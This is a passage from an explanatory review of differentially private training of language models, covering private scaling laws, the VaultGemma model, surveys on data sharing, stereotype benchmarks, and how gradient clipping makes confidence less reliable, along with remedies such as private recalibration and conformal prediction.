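They trained versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. For each size they tried 18 levels of noise, plus none, and recorded the loss every 100 steps for up to 128,000 steps. They kept the real batch at 1,024 throughout and measured the noise on the average gradient, which is σ divided by the batch size. This let them predict the result for a batch of a million without running one, by calculating how much noise such a batch would carry and looking up the loss at that noise level.

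To predict longer runs, they fitted the curve

loss = E + A ÷ steps^α

separately for each model size and noise level, where E is the loss that endless training would approach and A and α describe how quickly it gets there. Between the measured points they interpolated. For any given computing budget, number of people and ε, they could then list every affordable combination of model size, batch size and steps and pick the one with the lowest predicted loss.

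Their main advice is to train a much smaller model with a much larger batch than one would without privacy. For a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, they recommend about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion under ordinary scaling laws. For ε between 1 and 10, they recommend training on 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 or so. In one comparison, a well-chosen private run matched the best standard recipe with a fifth of the computing power, and matched the recipe based on ordinary scaling laws with less than a hundredth.

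More computing power stops helping after a point. With 100 million people in the data and ε = 1, the predicted loss levels off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Beyond that, only more people or a larger ε reduces the loss. In their figures, the lowest achievable loss is 4.63 with 100,000 people and ε = 64, and 4.62 with a million people and ε = 4. Ten times as many people reduced the loss about as much as an ε sixteen times larger, so a developer who can get data from more people need not weaken the guarantee.

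They also found that the best training recipe at ε = 1,000 was still more like the recipe for ε = 1 than like ordinary training. A budget of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against someone trying to find out whether a person's record is in the data, yet the noise still affects training. This supports the engineering view, because the definition of differential privacy can't be what limits the model at that budget. However, earlier work found that training with even larger budgets still helps against attempts to reconstruct training records.

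The study covers only pre-training, with one type of model and one dataset. McKenna and colleagues also assumed that the real batch size hardly matters once the noise level is fixed, but their own checks suggest this is not quite true.

### VaultGemma

Google tested these predictions at a larger scale with VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model. The team refined the method by fitting the best learning rate for each setting, and the final loss came within 1% of the prediction. They used 2,048 of Google's AI chips to train on the same 13-trillion-token collection as the ordinary Gemma 2 27B, and cut the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make room for very large batches. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. With batches of about 518,000 sequences and σ = 0.614, the noise vector at each step was about 4% as long as the longest gradient a sequence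 could contribute, compared with 13 times as long in the image example with batches of 64.

Because the team packed short documents together and split long ones, one protected sequence may hold several people's texts or only part of one. A document that fills three sequences and enters the mixture seven times takes up 21 sequences. Each sequence has a limit of ε = 2, so the simplest accounting gives the whole document a limit of ε = 42, which is too high to limit anything in practice, though the team sampled most documents fewer than three times. When developers know which user contributed each text, Google recommends protecting everything a user contributed instead.

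*VaultGemma* compares its model with the ordinary Gemma 3 1B and with GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the last column shows the score expected from random guessing.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 25 |
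| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given | 33 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, free answers) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | about 0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That is slightly generous. VaultGemma beats GPT-2 XL on three of the six tests they share, but two of those wins are by less than a point, and it loses by 13 points on ARC-Challenge, where it scores barely above chance. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts. Privacy does not explain all of the gaps with Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 is a newer design and VaultGemma followed the older Gemma 2 recipe.

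The team also tested whether the model had memorised its training text. They gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with at most 10% of them changed. They detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but some in every ordinary Gemma model they tested. The test detects only exact or near copies, so it can't show whether the model learned a fact and would state it in other words. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the model has essentially not learned a fact found in only one sequence, but will generally have learned one that appears in many. That is the loss expected from Feldman's argument, and better engineering at ε = 2 does not remove it. In VaultGemma's model card, Google calls the trade-off between privacy and usefulness inherent, though the team expects to narrow the gap.

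As of early December 2026, no one appears to have released a model larger than VaultGemma that was pre-trained privately from scratch. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 conference talk, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues still use VaultGemma as their proof that private training works at production scale, and they spend most of the talk on fine-tuning. McKenna and colleagues' estimates suggest that progress is slow because training even a one-billion-parameter model optimally might require data from a billion people, at ε of about 10.

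### From average loss to trustworthy advice

The scaling laws predict only the average loss over all text. Suppose a better training recipe lowers the loss by 1.0 on 99% of the text but does not improve it on the remaining 1%, which is about rare diseases. The average would still fall by 0.99, and nobody could tell from it that patients with rare diseases would get the same poor advice as before.

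Larger batches also don't reduce the distortion from clipping. In the invented batch of four patients, clipping alone reversed the direction the first parameter moved. A batch of four million patients in the same proportions would move it in the same wrong direction, with hardly any noise. Clipping removes most of the influence of the patients about whom the model was most wrong, and if they come mostly from one small group, that group loses the most influence. Raising C reduces the distortion but increases the noise in proportion to C.

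The loss depends partly on a model's confidence, because it penalises the model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. But a lower loss doesn't guarantee better calibration. The 2017 study of modern neural networks found that newer designs made fewer errors but were less well calibrated, and better private training methods could likewise reduce errors while worsening calibration.

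To show that better training methods can make private models' advice more calibrated and honest, engineers would need to train two models on the same data at the same ε, one with an older recipe and one with an improved recipe, and compare their calibration error, false statements and subgroup gaps. McKenna and colleagues modelled only average loss, and the VaultGemma team reported benchmark scores but not calibration error or results by group.

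## The view that privacy protection improves advice

The engineers and the theorists of rare cases both compare a private model with an ordinary model trained on the same data. Some researchers think this comparison is unfair. They argue that without a privacy guarantee, people and institutions would have withheld or falsified the data, so the ordinary model would never have had it. Others accept the comparison but argue that a private model's flaws are easier to find before release and that it may learn fewer stereotypes.

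### Data that people would otherwise withhold

People who distrust a data collector often leave out personal information or give false answers, as Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*. Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 heart failure patients whether they drink heavily. Two thousand of them do, but half of those deny it because they fear that an insurer will find out, so the hospital records only 1,000 heavy drinkers. Publishing the count under differential privacy at ε = 1 would add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients, so the guarantee would make the figure more accurate if it persuaded even ten people to tell the truth. Training a neural network with differential privacy requires far more noise, so the guarantee would have to persuade many more people.

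Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, turn this into a method for choosing ε. The analyst wants a large ε for accuracy, but a person may refuse to join unless ε is small. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (2026) describes the same trade-off for organisations, such as hospitals deciding whether to pool their records.

*I need a better description* (Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, 2021) examined whether privacy guarantees change what people share, using two surveys of 2,424 American online workers in total. Each person imagined being asked for either their medical records, for research, or their salary, for a pay transparency project. In the first survey, 1,216 people picked the kinds of leak they would want to know about before deciding whether to share. For each kind they picked, the survey showed a randomly chosen risk, which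 was either zero, the same as the risk of a bank account breach in the next year, or higher than that.

The table shows how much "no risk" of a given leak, compared with the highest risk, raised the odds of sharing among people who cared about that leak. The last column applies to standard differential privacy, where the organisation holds the raw data and adds noise only to what it publishes.

| Possible leak | People who cared | Odds of sharing at "no risk" | Does standard differential privacy prevent it? |
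|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing with other organisations | 60% | 2.0 times | No |
| The organisation itself sees the data | 55% | 1.6 times | No |
| Hackers | 52% | 3.0 times | No |
| A data analyst sees the data | 44% | no clear effect | No |
| Published charts | 41% | no clear effect | Yes |
| Police with a court order | 40% | 2.1 times | No |

People were more willing to share when the survey ruled out leaks that standard differential privacy does not prevent. Ruling out the one leak it does prevent made no clear difference. The survey didn't cover leaks through an AI model, which people may fear more than leaks through a chart.

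For the second survey, Cummings and colleagues collected 76 real descriptions of differential privacy from companies, the press and academic work, and condensed them into six. They showed 1,208 people one of the six or no description at all. None clearly raised willingness to share, though with only about 170 people per group, the survey could have missed a modest effect. Some descriptions misled people. Those who read that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset" had 2.6 times the odds of believing that hackers could not get their information, a belief that is false if the organisation stores the raw data.

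Xiong and colleagues got a more favourable result. They asked people to imagine a health app that requested answers to 14 questions, seven of them on sensitive topics such as drug use or surgery. People who read about differential privacy were more willing to share the sensitive answers with the app's server than people who read only about the benefits of sharing, but they were not clearly more willing to share across all 14 questions. The analysis excluded everyone who failed a second check of whether they recognised the technique, so the result applies to people who had taken in the description.

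Clear explanations also helped people understand the limits of the protection. Only 19% of people who read a definition correctly answered a question about what an attacker could learn by breaking into the company's database, compared with 87% of those who read a description that spelled out the consequences. In a separate test with descriptions of this kind, people agreed to let the server use their answers 53% of the time under standard differential privacy and 59% under local differential privacy, where the phone adds noise before sending anything. However, at the same ε, the error under local privacy is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of users, or about 100 for 10,000 users.

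The size of ε raises a similar problem. Weiss, Kreuter and Habernal (2023), in *To Share or Not to Share*, did not mention differential privacy to their 311 participants, most of them British. They converted ε and the number of people in the dataset into a risk, worded as "in 1 out of so many cases data misuse can occur", and asked each person 225 times whether they would share. For medical records, a majority agreed up to ε = 0.80 if the dataset covered 10,000 people, 2.18 if it covered 100,000, and 5.93 if it covered ten million. For chat messages, the limits were lower, at 0.38 with 100,000 people and 3.01 with ten million.

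On these figures, a hospital could offer ε = 2 only if it had about 100,000 patients' records, and ε = 8 would not win a majority at any size tested. Weiss and colleagues used a worst-case risk, so people may have refused guarantees that would protect them well in practice. Still, both experiments suggest that people prefer the protections that reduce accuracy most, a small ε or local noise. Weiss and colleagues expect that a model trained at ε = 0.31, the average limit for 10,000 people, would probably be useless.

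All these choices were hypothetical. *The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior*, by Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, instead measured how small changes in privacy affected what players contributed in a laboratory game, though that is quite different from sharing a medical file. Other incentives may matter more than privacy. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (2025) found that offering a marketplace raised people's willingness to share their X posts by 12 to 25 percentage points compared with asking for a donation. Within the marketplace, offering a tool to remove sensitive data before sharing made no significant difference.

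The argument is most convincing where the law or an institution's own rules would otherwise block the data entirely, because without privacy protection there would be no model. The experiments give little reason to think that the guarantees developers now use would lead individual patients to share much more data.

### Flaws that show in the training data

An ordinary neural network can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its results on that data are a poor guide to how it will treat new people. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) show in *What You See is What You Get* that differential privacy limits the difference between a model's behavior on its training data and its behavior on new data.

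Distributional generalization means that, for every score from 0 to 1 that depends on the model and one record, the average over the training records and the average over new records from the same population differ by at most a fixed amount, on average over training runs. One such score is whether the model is wrong about a patient.

To see why privacy implies this, imagine training one model on data that include patient A and another on the same data with patient B in A's place. Differential privacy makes the two models hard to tell apart, so A's record should get nearly the same score from both. But one model has trained on A, and to the other A is a new patient. From this, Kulynych and colleagues derive

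difference between training and new data ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 0.1 the limit is 5 percentage points. It rises to 46 points at ε = 1, 76 at ε = 2 and 99.9 at ε = 8, where it rules out almost nothing. The definition alone provably allows no better limit. These figures assume that the guarantee covers swapping one record for another. If it covers only adding or removing a record, a swap counts as two changes and the limits are weaker.

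The measured differences were much smaller than these limits. Kulynych and colleagues trained models to tell whether celebrities in photographs were blond. Only 1,387 of about 163,000 training photos showed blond men, and the models did worst on this group.

| Training method | Accuracy on blond men, training photos | Accuracy on blond men, new photos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 42% |
| Ordinary, sampling small groups more often | 100% | 38% |
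| DP-SGD | 41% | 29% |
| DP-SGD, sampling small groups more often | 96% | 85% |

DP-SGD gave blond men worse predictions than ordinary training did, but a developer could have seen the errors on the training photos. Sampling small groups more often then fixed most of the problem. The same remedy failed with ordinary training because that model already fitted nearly all the training photos of blond men.

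A developer can also find such flaws in an ordinary model by testing it on records kept out of training, which would have revealed the 42%. Private training is more useful when a group is too small to spare records for testing, or when the developer wants a remedy applied in training to carry over to new people. Even then, ordinary methods can match it. Ordinary training that gave small groups more weight, penalized large parameters and stopped early reached 89% on the worst-off group of photos, against 86% for the private method. Checking a private model against its own training records also uses some of the privacy budget if the developer publishes or acts on the results.

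Sampling small groups more often also lowers overall accuracy. Someone whose photo enters more batches needs more protection, so the developer must add more noise to keep the same privacy budget, ε. With ε between 2 and 12, this sampling narrowed the accuracy gap between groups of celebrities by 40 to 60 points and lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points. Overall accuracy fell much further on a set of wildlife photographs in which the smallest group had 309 of 550,000 images.

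The theorem concerns averages over many training runs, so it guarantees less about any single model. Kulynych and colleagues construct a training procedure that satisfies distributional generalization perfectly but always produces models that do little better than a coin toss on new data. The model gets every training example right in half the runs and every one wrong in the other half, so its average accuracy is the same on training data and new data. If a hospital trained one model this way, a perfect training score would not show how well the model would do on new patients.

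They also prove a stronger version that excludes this case and extends to calibration, but its limits are too loose to be useful. With ten confidence bins and ε = 0.1, it allows the expected calibration error on new patients to differ from the error on training patients by as much as 2, although the error can never exceed 1. Lowering that limit to 0.05 would require ε of about 0.0025 and more than a million records. Even a small difference would not make the confidence figures accurate, since private models can be miscalibrated on their training data.

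### Fewer learned stereotypes

A model that associates nurses with women and engineers with men may give poorer advice to people who don't fit the pattern. If such associations come from memorised text, private training might weaken them. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026) tested this in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* by comparing VaultGemma (ε = 2) with two ordinary models: Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size, and Gemma 2 2B, which is larger but has the same design.

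The sentence-scoring tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and a matching one that goes against the stereotype. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50 is neutral.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, filling in a word | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
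| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | 52.0 | 54.1 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs (nine kinds of bias) | 58.0 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
| WinoBias Type 1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 62.1 |
| WinoBias Type 2 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 61.9 |

WinoBias tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations in a stereotyped way. Working out whom "he" or "she" refers to requires knowledge of the world in Type 1 sentences, while grammar is enough in Type 2. VaultGemma was almost neutral on Type 1 and no different from the other models on Type 2. Its lead over Gemma 3 on the two StereoSet tests is only about two points on roughly 2,100 items each, which could be chance. The differences on CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias Type 1 are less likely to be due to chance.

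Tenorio and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise stop the model from memorising frequent pairings of groups and stereotyped traits. But differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one record, and a common stereotype appears in very many records. Feldman's argument about rare cases implies instead that the model would lose the unusual counterexamples and keep the stereotype. Tenorio and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which private fine-tuning made stereotyped output more common, because examples that went against the stereotype had less influence.

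VaultGemma may also prefer stereotypes less often because it has learned less overall. Its benchmark scores are well below Gemma 3's, and Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models, had the strongest preference for stereotypes on every test. Tenorio and colleagues did not compare VaultGemma with an equally weak ordinary model, a comparison that would help to separate the effect of privacy from the effect of ability.

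When the models wrote text, the results were mixed. On prompts drawn from Wikipedia, VaultGemma had the smallest gap in how respectfully it described men and women, at 0.75 points compared with 5.4 for Gemma 3 and 4.0 for Gemma 2. On prompts built from templates, it had the largest gap, at 2.35 points compared with 0.90 and 1.96. VaultGemma wrote the least toxic text on the template prompts, but it never had the smallest gap between groups in how positive or negative its text was.

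The tests closest to advice were uninformative. When asked to predict income, reoffending or credit risk from a person's details, the models mostly scored near the 50% expected from guessing, and on reoffending they gave the same answer for everybody. On multiple-choice questions about social groups, VaultGemma got 31% to 36% right, where guessing gives 33%, and its stereotype scores were all close to 50, as they would be for any model that answers at random.

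## Whether private training makes confidence less reliable

In their 2022 study, Zhang and colleagues found that private training made calibration worse on all seven tasks they tried. They had raised the possibility that it would help, since ordinary networks often become overconfident by fitting their training data too closely, and a privately trained model cannot memorise individuals. They attribute the worse calibration more to clipping than to noise. A small calculation shows how clipping alone can make a model overconfident.

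### Overconfidence from clipping alone

Suppose a hospital has the records of many identical heart failure patients, 70% of whom stayed out of hospital. The model has to give all of them the same probability p of staying out. During training, each patient who stayed out pushes p up with strength 1 − p, and each patient who came back pushes it down with strength p. (These strengths are the gradients of the usual training loss with respect to the log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), the score that a classifier turns into a probability.) Training settles where the pushes balance:

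0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × p

This gives p = 0.70, which is correct.

Now limit every push to 0.1. While p is between 0.1 and 0.9, every patient pushes with the same strength, and because more of them push up than down, p keeps rising. Above 0.9, the patients who stayed out push with less than 0.1, but clipping still holds the others at 0.1. The balance becomes

0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.3 × 0.1

which gives p ≈ 0.957. A man who resembles these patients would hear that he has a 96% chance of staying out. That implies that about one such patient in 23 comes back, when in fact three in ten do.

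Clipping makes the model overconfident because it shrinks the gradients of the patients the model got wrong, and only those gradients push it to be less sure. The model still predicts that everyone in the group will stay out of the hospital and is still right 70% of the time, so an accuracy test would miss the problem. Noise doesn't bias the model's confidence, because it pushes the predicted probability up as often as down.

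More data doesn't remove the error either. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that in logistic regression, the kind of model in this example, aggressive clipping can leave an error that stays the same size as the number of records, n, grows, while the best achievable error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

In a real network, each push is multiplied by a factor that depends on how strongly the parameters affect the score. If that factor is 10, clipping at 0.1 works like clipping at 0.01 in the example, and p settles at 99.6%. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) shows that the distortion also depends on how asymmetric the gradients are. If exactly half the patients came back, the pushes would mirror each other and clipping would favour neither side. The paper also reports that gradients on two real datasets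 soon became fairly symmetric during training. This suggests that clipping might do little harm in practice, but the calibration tests described below suggest that it does make confidence less reliable.

An engineer can correct the 96% by dividing its log-odds by a number called the temperature. The log-odds are about 3.11 for 0.957 and about 0.85 for 0.70, so a temperature of about 3.7 restores 70%. But patients with other risks need different temperatures. The table applies the same calculation to groups of identical patients with different outcomes.

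| Patients who really stay out | Confidence after clipping at 0.1 | Confidence after dividing by 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 90% | 65% |
| 60% | 93% | 67% |
| 70% | 96% | 70% |
| 80% | 97.5% | 73% |
| 90% | 99% | 77% |

Clipping pushes the model's confidence to between 90% and 99% for patients whose actual chances range from near 50% to 90%. Applying a single temperature improves calibration for the four groups with lower chances, but for patients with a 90% chance, the model goes from 9 points overconfident to 13 points underconfident.

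### Seven tasks at ε = 8

Zhang and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. They started from models pre-trained on public data and trained them further on each task, with and without privacy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, for the four text tasks. For the three image tasks, they trained only a final layer on top of a frozen image model. The table gives accuracy as a percentage and ECE as a fraction. The last two columns show the private models after private recalibration by temperature scaling and by Platt scaling.

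| Task | Accuracy, private | Accuracy, ordinary | ECE, private | ECE, ordinary | ECE, private + temperature | ECE, private + Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 82.8 | 86.4 | 0.166 | 0.070 | 0.085 | 0.049 |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 85.0 | 91.4 | 0.149 | 0.028 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 86.9 | 90.4 | 0.130 | 0.089 | 0.064 | 0.067 |
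| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 89.2 | 93.2 | 0.105 | 0.043 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 79.5 | 83.0 | 0.090 | 0.079 | 0.022 | 0.012 |
| SUN397 (kinds of scene) | 68.4 | 70.4 | 0.130 | 0.106 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 75.8 | 82.5 | 0.154 | 0.035 | 0.054 | 0.055 |

The gap varies a lot. On CIFAR-10, private training raised ECE by only 0.011, but on QNLI it raised ECE fivefold while accuracy fell by about six points.

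The text results are worse than they look from ECE alone. A model that is right 82.8% of the time and completely certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.172, and the private MNLI model had 0.166. On the other three text tasks, the private model's ECE is within 0.003 of that of an equally accurate model that is always certain. A user would have learned almost nothing from the private models' confidence figures, because nearly all of them were close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues clipped at 0.1 on the text tasks and at 1.0 on the image tasks, which may partly explain why the text models' confidence was so extreme.

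### Separating clipping from other causes

Private training changes several things at once, so Zhang and colleagues ran further tests to find out which of them damages calibration.

They first varied the clipping limit C while keeping ε at 8. On synthetic data with two classes, raising C from 0.1 to 10 hardly changed accuracy but improved calibration a lot. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI, a higher C lowered ECE only slightly. Removing clipping but keeping the noise, which gives no privacy guarantee, greatly lowered ECE and raised accuracy.

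Less accurate models are often less well calibrated, so lower accuracy might have explained the calibration gap. To check this, the researchers stopped training the ordinary model early, when its accuracy was within one point of the private model's. The ordinary model was still much better calibrated.

They also compared DP-SGD with common methods for preventing overfitting, since noise and clipping also restrain a model. Ordinary training on MNLI, stopped after two passes over the data, reached 84.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.029. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reached 83.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.063 at its strongest reported setting. These methods lowered accuracy somewhat but kept confidence reliable, whereas private training worsened both accuracy and calibration.

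In the same comparison, the ordinary model's calibration depended on training choices. One ordinary model, trained for eight passes with the default settings, was the most accurate at 86.8%, but its ECE was 0.187, worse than both the private model's 0.166 and the ordinary model's 0.070 in the table. A hospital that overtrains an ordinary model can therefore end up with confidence figures just as misleading as a private model's.

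In the test closest to the calculation with identical patients, Zhang and colleagues replaced 60% of the MNLI training labels with random ones. MNLI has three possible labels, so a third of the random ones are right by chance. That leaves 60% of all the labels correct, so the best possible classifier should be at most 60% confident. The privately trained model still gave confidence figures near 100%.

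The private models were also miscalibrated on their own training data. On QNLI, their ECE was similarly high on training data and new data. Ordinary networks, by contrast, are often calibrated on their training data and overconfident only on new data. The QNLI result fits the finding of Kulynych and colleagues that a private model's flaws tend to show up in its training data.

### Private recalibration

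Zhang and colleagues correct the confidence after training, in three steps.

1. Split the private records at random, with 90% for training and 10% for recalibration.
2. Train the model with DP-SGD on the 90%.
3. Freeze the model and use DP-SGD on the other 10% to fit a small correction that makes the stated probabilities match the real outcomes as well as possible.

Temperature scaling corrects the model's confidence by dividing all its scores by a single number. This never changes which answer comes first, so it can't affect accuracy. Platt scaling multiplies the scores by fitted weights and adds an offset, so it can adjust each possible answer differently.

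Recalibration keeps the privacy guarantee at ε = 8, as long as the split doesn't depend on what the records contain. Two such analyses of the same records would add up to ε = 16, but here each record goes into only one part. Private training protects the patient files in the training part, and recalibration uses the finished model without going back to those files. The private fitting step protects the files in the recalibration part, which the model never trained on. Zhang and colleagues also used fixed settings for the fitting step, because trying many settings on the recalibration data would have leaked information about it.

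Training on 90% of the data lowered accuracy by one point at most. Fitting the temperature privately gave almost exactly the same expected calibration error (ECE) as fitting it without privacy, because the temperature is a single number and is easy to estimate despite the noise added for privacy.

Across the seven tasks and both methods, recalibration reduced ECE 3.1-fold on average, with temperature scaling averaging about 2.3-fold and Platt scaling about 3.9-fold. On QNLI, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.092, more than three times that of the ordinary model, while Platt scaling almost closed the gap. On CIFAR-10, the recalibrated private model was better calibrated than the ordinary one, but Zhang and colleagues did not recalibrate the ordinary models. The results therefore show that a recalibrated private model can match an ordinary model that has not been recalibrated, which is easier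 than matching one that has.

At ε = 3, miscalibration before correction grew on two of the three image tasks, with ECE rising to 0.281 on SUN397 and 0.246 on Food101. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.018 and 0.060. Platt scaling left ECE at 0.283 on SUN397, probably because it has many more numbers to fit when there are 397 possible answers, which added too much noise for the correction to work. Temperature scaling is the safer choice when the budget is small or there are many possible answers. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2025) likewise found that it worked best when many clients recalibrate a shared model under user-level privacy.

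### Clipping all gradients by the same factor

Another approach is to prevent the overconfidence during training, as Bu, Wang and Long (2021) proposed in *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Their method, global clipping, sets a second, much higher limit Z and discards any gradient longer than Z. It then multiplies all the others by the same factor, C ÷ Z, instead of shrinking only the long ones. No gradient can end up longer than C, so the same noise gives the same privacy guarantee.

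With Z = 1 and C = 0.1, global clipping makes every push in the example of the identical patients a tenth as strong. The pushes balance when 0.7 × (1 − p) × 0.1 = 0.3 × p × 0.1, so p is again 0.70. However, the signal is weaker for the same amount of noise. When p is 0.5, the average upward push is 0.02 under global clipping, compared with 0.04 under standard clipping. Global clipping also removes all influence from patients whose gradients exceed Z, while standard clipping leaves them some.

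Bu and colleagues measured ECE on three tasks with small budgets. SNLI, like MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Data | ECE, ordinary | ECE, standard clipping | ECE, global clipping | Private accuracy, standard → global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ε ≈ 2.0) | 0.139 | 0.200 | 0.033 | 47.6% → 43.5% |
| SNLI (ε ≈ 1.3) | 0.130 | 0.220 | 0.176 | 74.1% → 73.1% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits (ε ≈ 2.3) | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 96% → 95% |

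On SNLI, they used standard clipping for 95% of the training, then global clipping for the rest. On CIFAR-10, they report that the model with standard clipping had an average confidence of 75.3%, almost 28 points above its accuracy, and an ECE of 0.200. These figures can't all describe the same set of predictions, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. At least one of them must come from a different run or calculation, though the gap and the ECE both indicate strong overconfidence.

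Zhang and colleagues tried global clipping on their seven tasks and found much smaller gains. It lowered ECE on the three image tasks (from 0.154 to 0.102 on Food101, for example), but it also lowered accuracy on SUN397 by six points. It made almost no difference on the four text tasks. Private recalibration gave a lower ECE on every task. Zhang and colleagues also tested a method from Knolle, Ziller and colleagues (2021), who treat the noise in private training as a way of sampling from many plausible models. Knolle and colleagues had reported a roughly fivefold reduction in ECE on MNIST, but Zhang and colleagues found that the method gave lower accuracy and a higher ECE than plain DP-SGD on all seven tasks.

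Bu and colleagues also argue in theory that noise does not affect how training converges if the training steps are infinitely small, but they accept that it will matter with steps of realistic size. The abstract of the version published in 2023, also titled *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, recommends a large clipping limit. At the same ε, a small limit usually gives the best accuracy but poor calibration, while a large one gives similar accuracy and much better calibration.

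According to existing theory, the limit C should be small when privacy is strong, because the noise grows in proportion to C. But Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, found that larger limits performed better under strong privacy when fine-tuning a pre-trained model. Their result concerns performance, not calibration, but it suggests that a developer who raises C to improve calibration may lose less accuracy than the theory predicts.

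### Lists of plausible answers

A developer can also have the system list every plausible answer instead of relying on a single percentage. For a chest X-ray, the list might be "viral pneumonia or bacterial pneumonia". The standard technique, conformal prediction, produces lists that contain the true answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%.

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model has not trained on.
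2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer, so a surprising case gets a high score.
3. Find the cut-off that about 90% of these scores fall below.
4. For a new patient, list every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

At least 90% of the lists will then contain the true answer, averaged over new patients and over the choice of calibration cases, provided the patients and calibration cases come from the same population. This holds even for a badly overconfident or inaccurate model, which produces longer lists. If a question has only two answers, a list containing both amounts to "I don't know".

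The cut-off depends on patients' records, so it can leak information even if the model is private. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) solved this in *Private Prediction Sets*. Their method sorts the scores into m bins and picks the cut-off at random, strongly favouring bins near the target percentile. To make up for the randomness, it aims higher than 90%:

target = (n + 1)(1 − α) ÷ (n(1 − γα)) + (2 ÷ (εn)) × ln(m ÷ (γα))

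Here 1 − α is the coverage the developer wants, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses to make the target as low as possible. With 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 bins, ε = 1 and 90% coverage, the target is about the 93rd percentile, so the lists get slightly longer. With only 100 cases, the target exceeds 100%. The cut-off must then be at least as high as the highest score seen, and the lists include almost every answer the model has not ruled out, so a small clinic could meet the guarantee and still get useless lists.

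Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 calibration images and ε = 8. The private cut-off lengthened the lists very slightly. Private training lengthened them more, because it reduced the model's accuracy from 73% to 67%. The researchers also tested the method on chest X-rays with three possible diagnoses, using a model trained without privacy that was right 75% of the time. After private calibration on 1,000 X-rays, the lists contained the true diagnosis in a median of 90.4% of cases across 1,000 random splits of the data.

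Later work aims to produce useful lists from fewer records. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that setting cases aside leaves less data for training, while noise in the cut-off can lengthen the lists or distort their coverage. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (2025) offers only an approximate guarantee, but its margin of error shrinks as the calibration set grows. In the paper's tests, coverage was similar to that of the non-private method.

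In *Beyond Data Splitting*, Cho and Awan (2026) use all the records for both training and calibration, with a single training run. Normally this would be a mistake, because a model tends to look better on records it has trained on. The privacy guarantee limits this effect, and Cho and Awan prove exactly how far coverage can fall short of the target at a given privacy level. Their method generally gave more informative lists than an existing private method that splits the data. This supports the view that privacy can help, since a hospital that trains its model privately can use the same guarantee again when it calibrates.

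### Unfamiliar data and different groups

All these corrections rely on calibration cases that resemble the people who will use the advice. To test what happens when they don't, Zhang and colleagues applied the models trained and recalibrated on MNLI to four other sets of sentence pairs, without further training.

| Test set | Private accuracy | ECE, private | ECE, private + Platt | ECE, ordinary |
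|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail (school science) | 77.6% | 0.217 | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| RTE (mostly news text) | 74.4% | 0.254 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| HANS (pairs that mislead models relying on shared words) | 52.0% | 0.479 | 0.348 | 0.269 |
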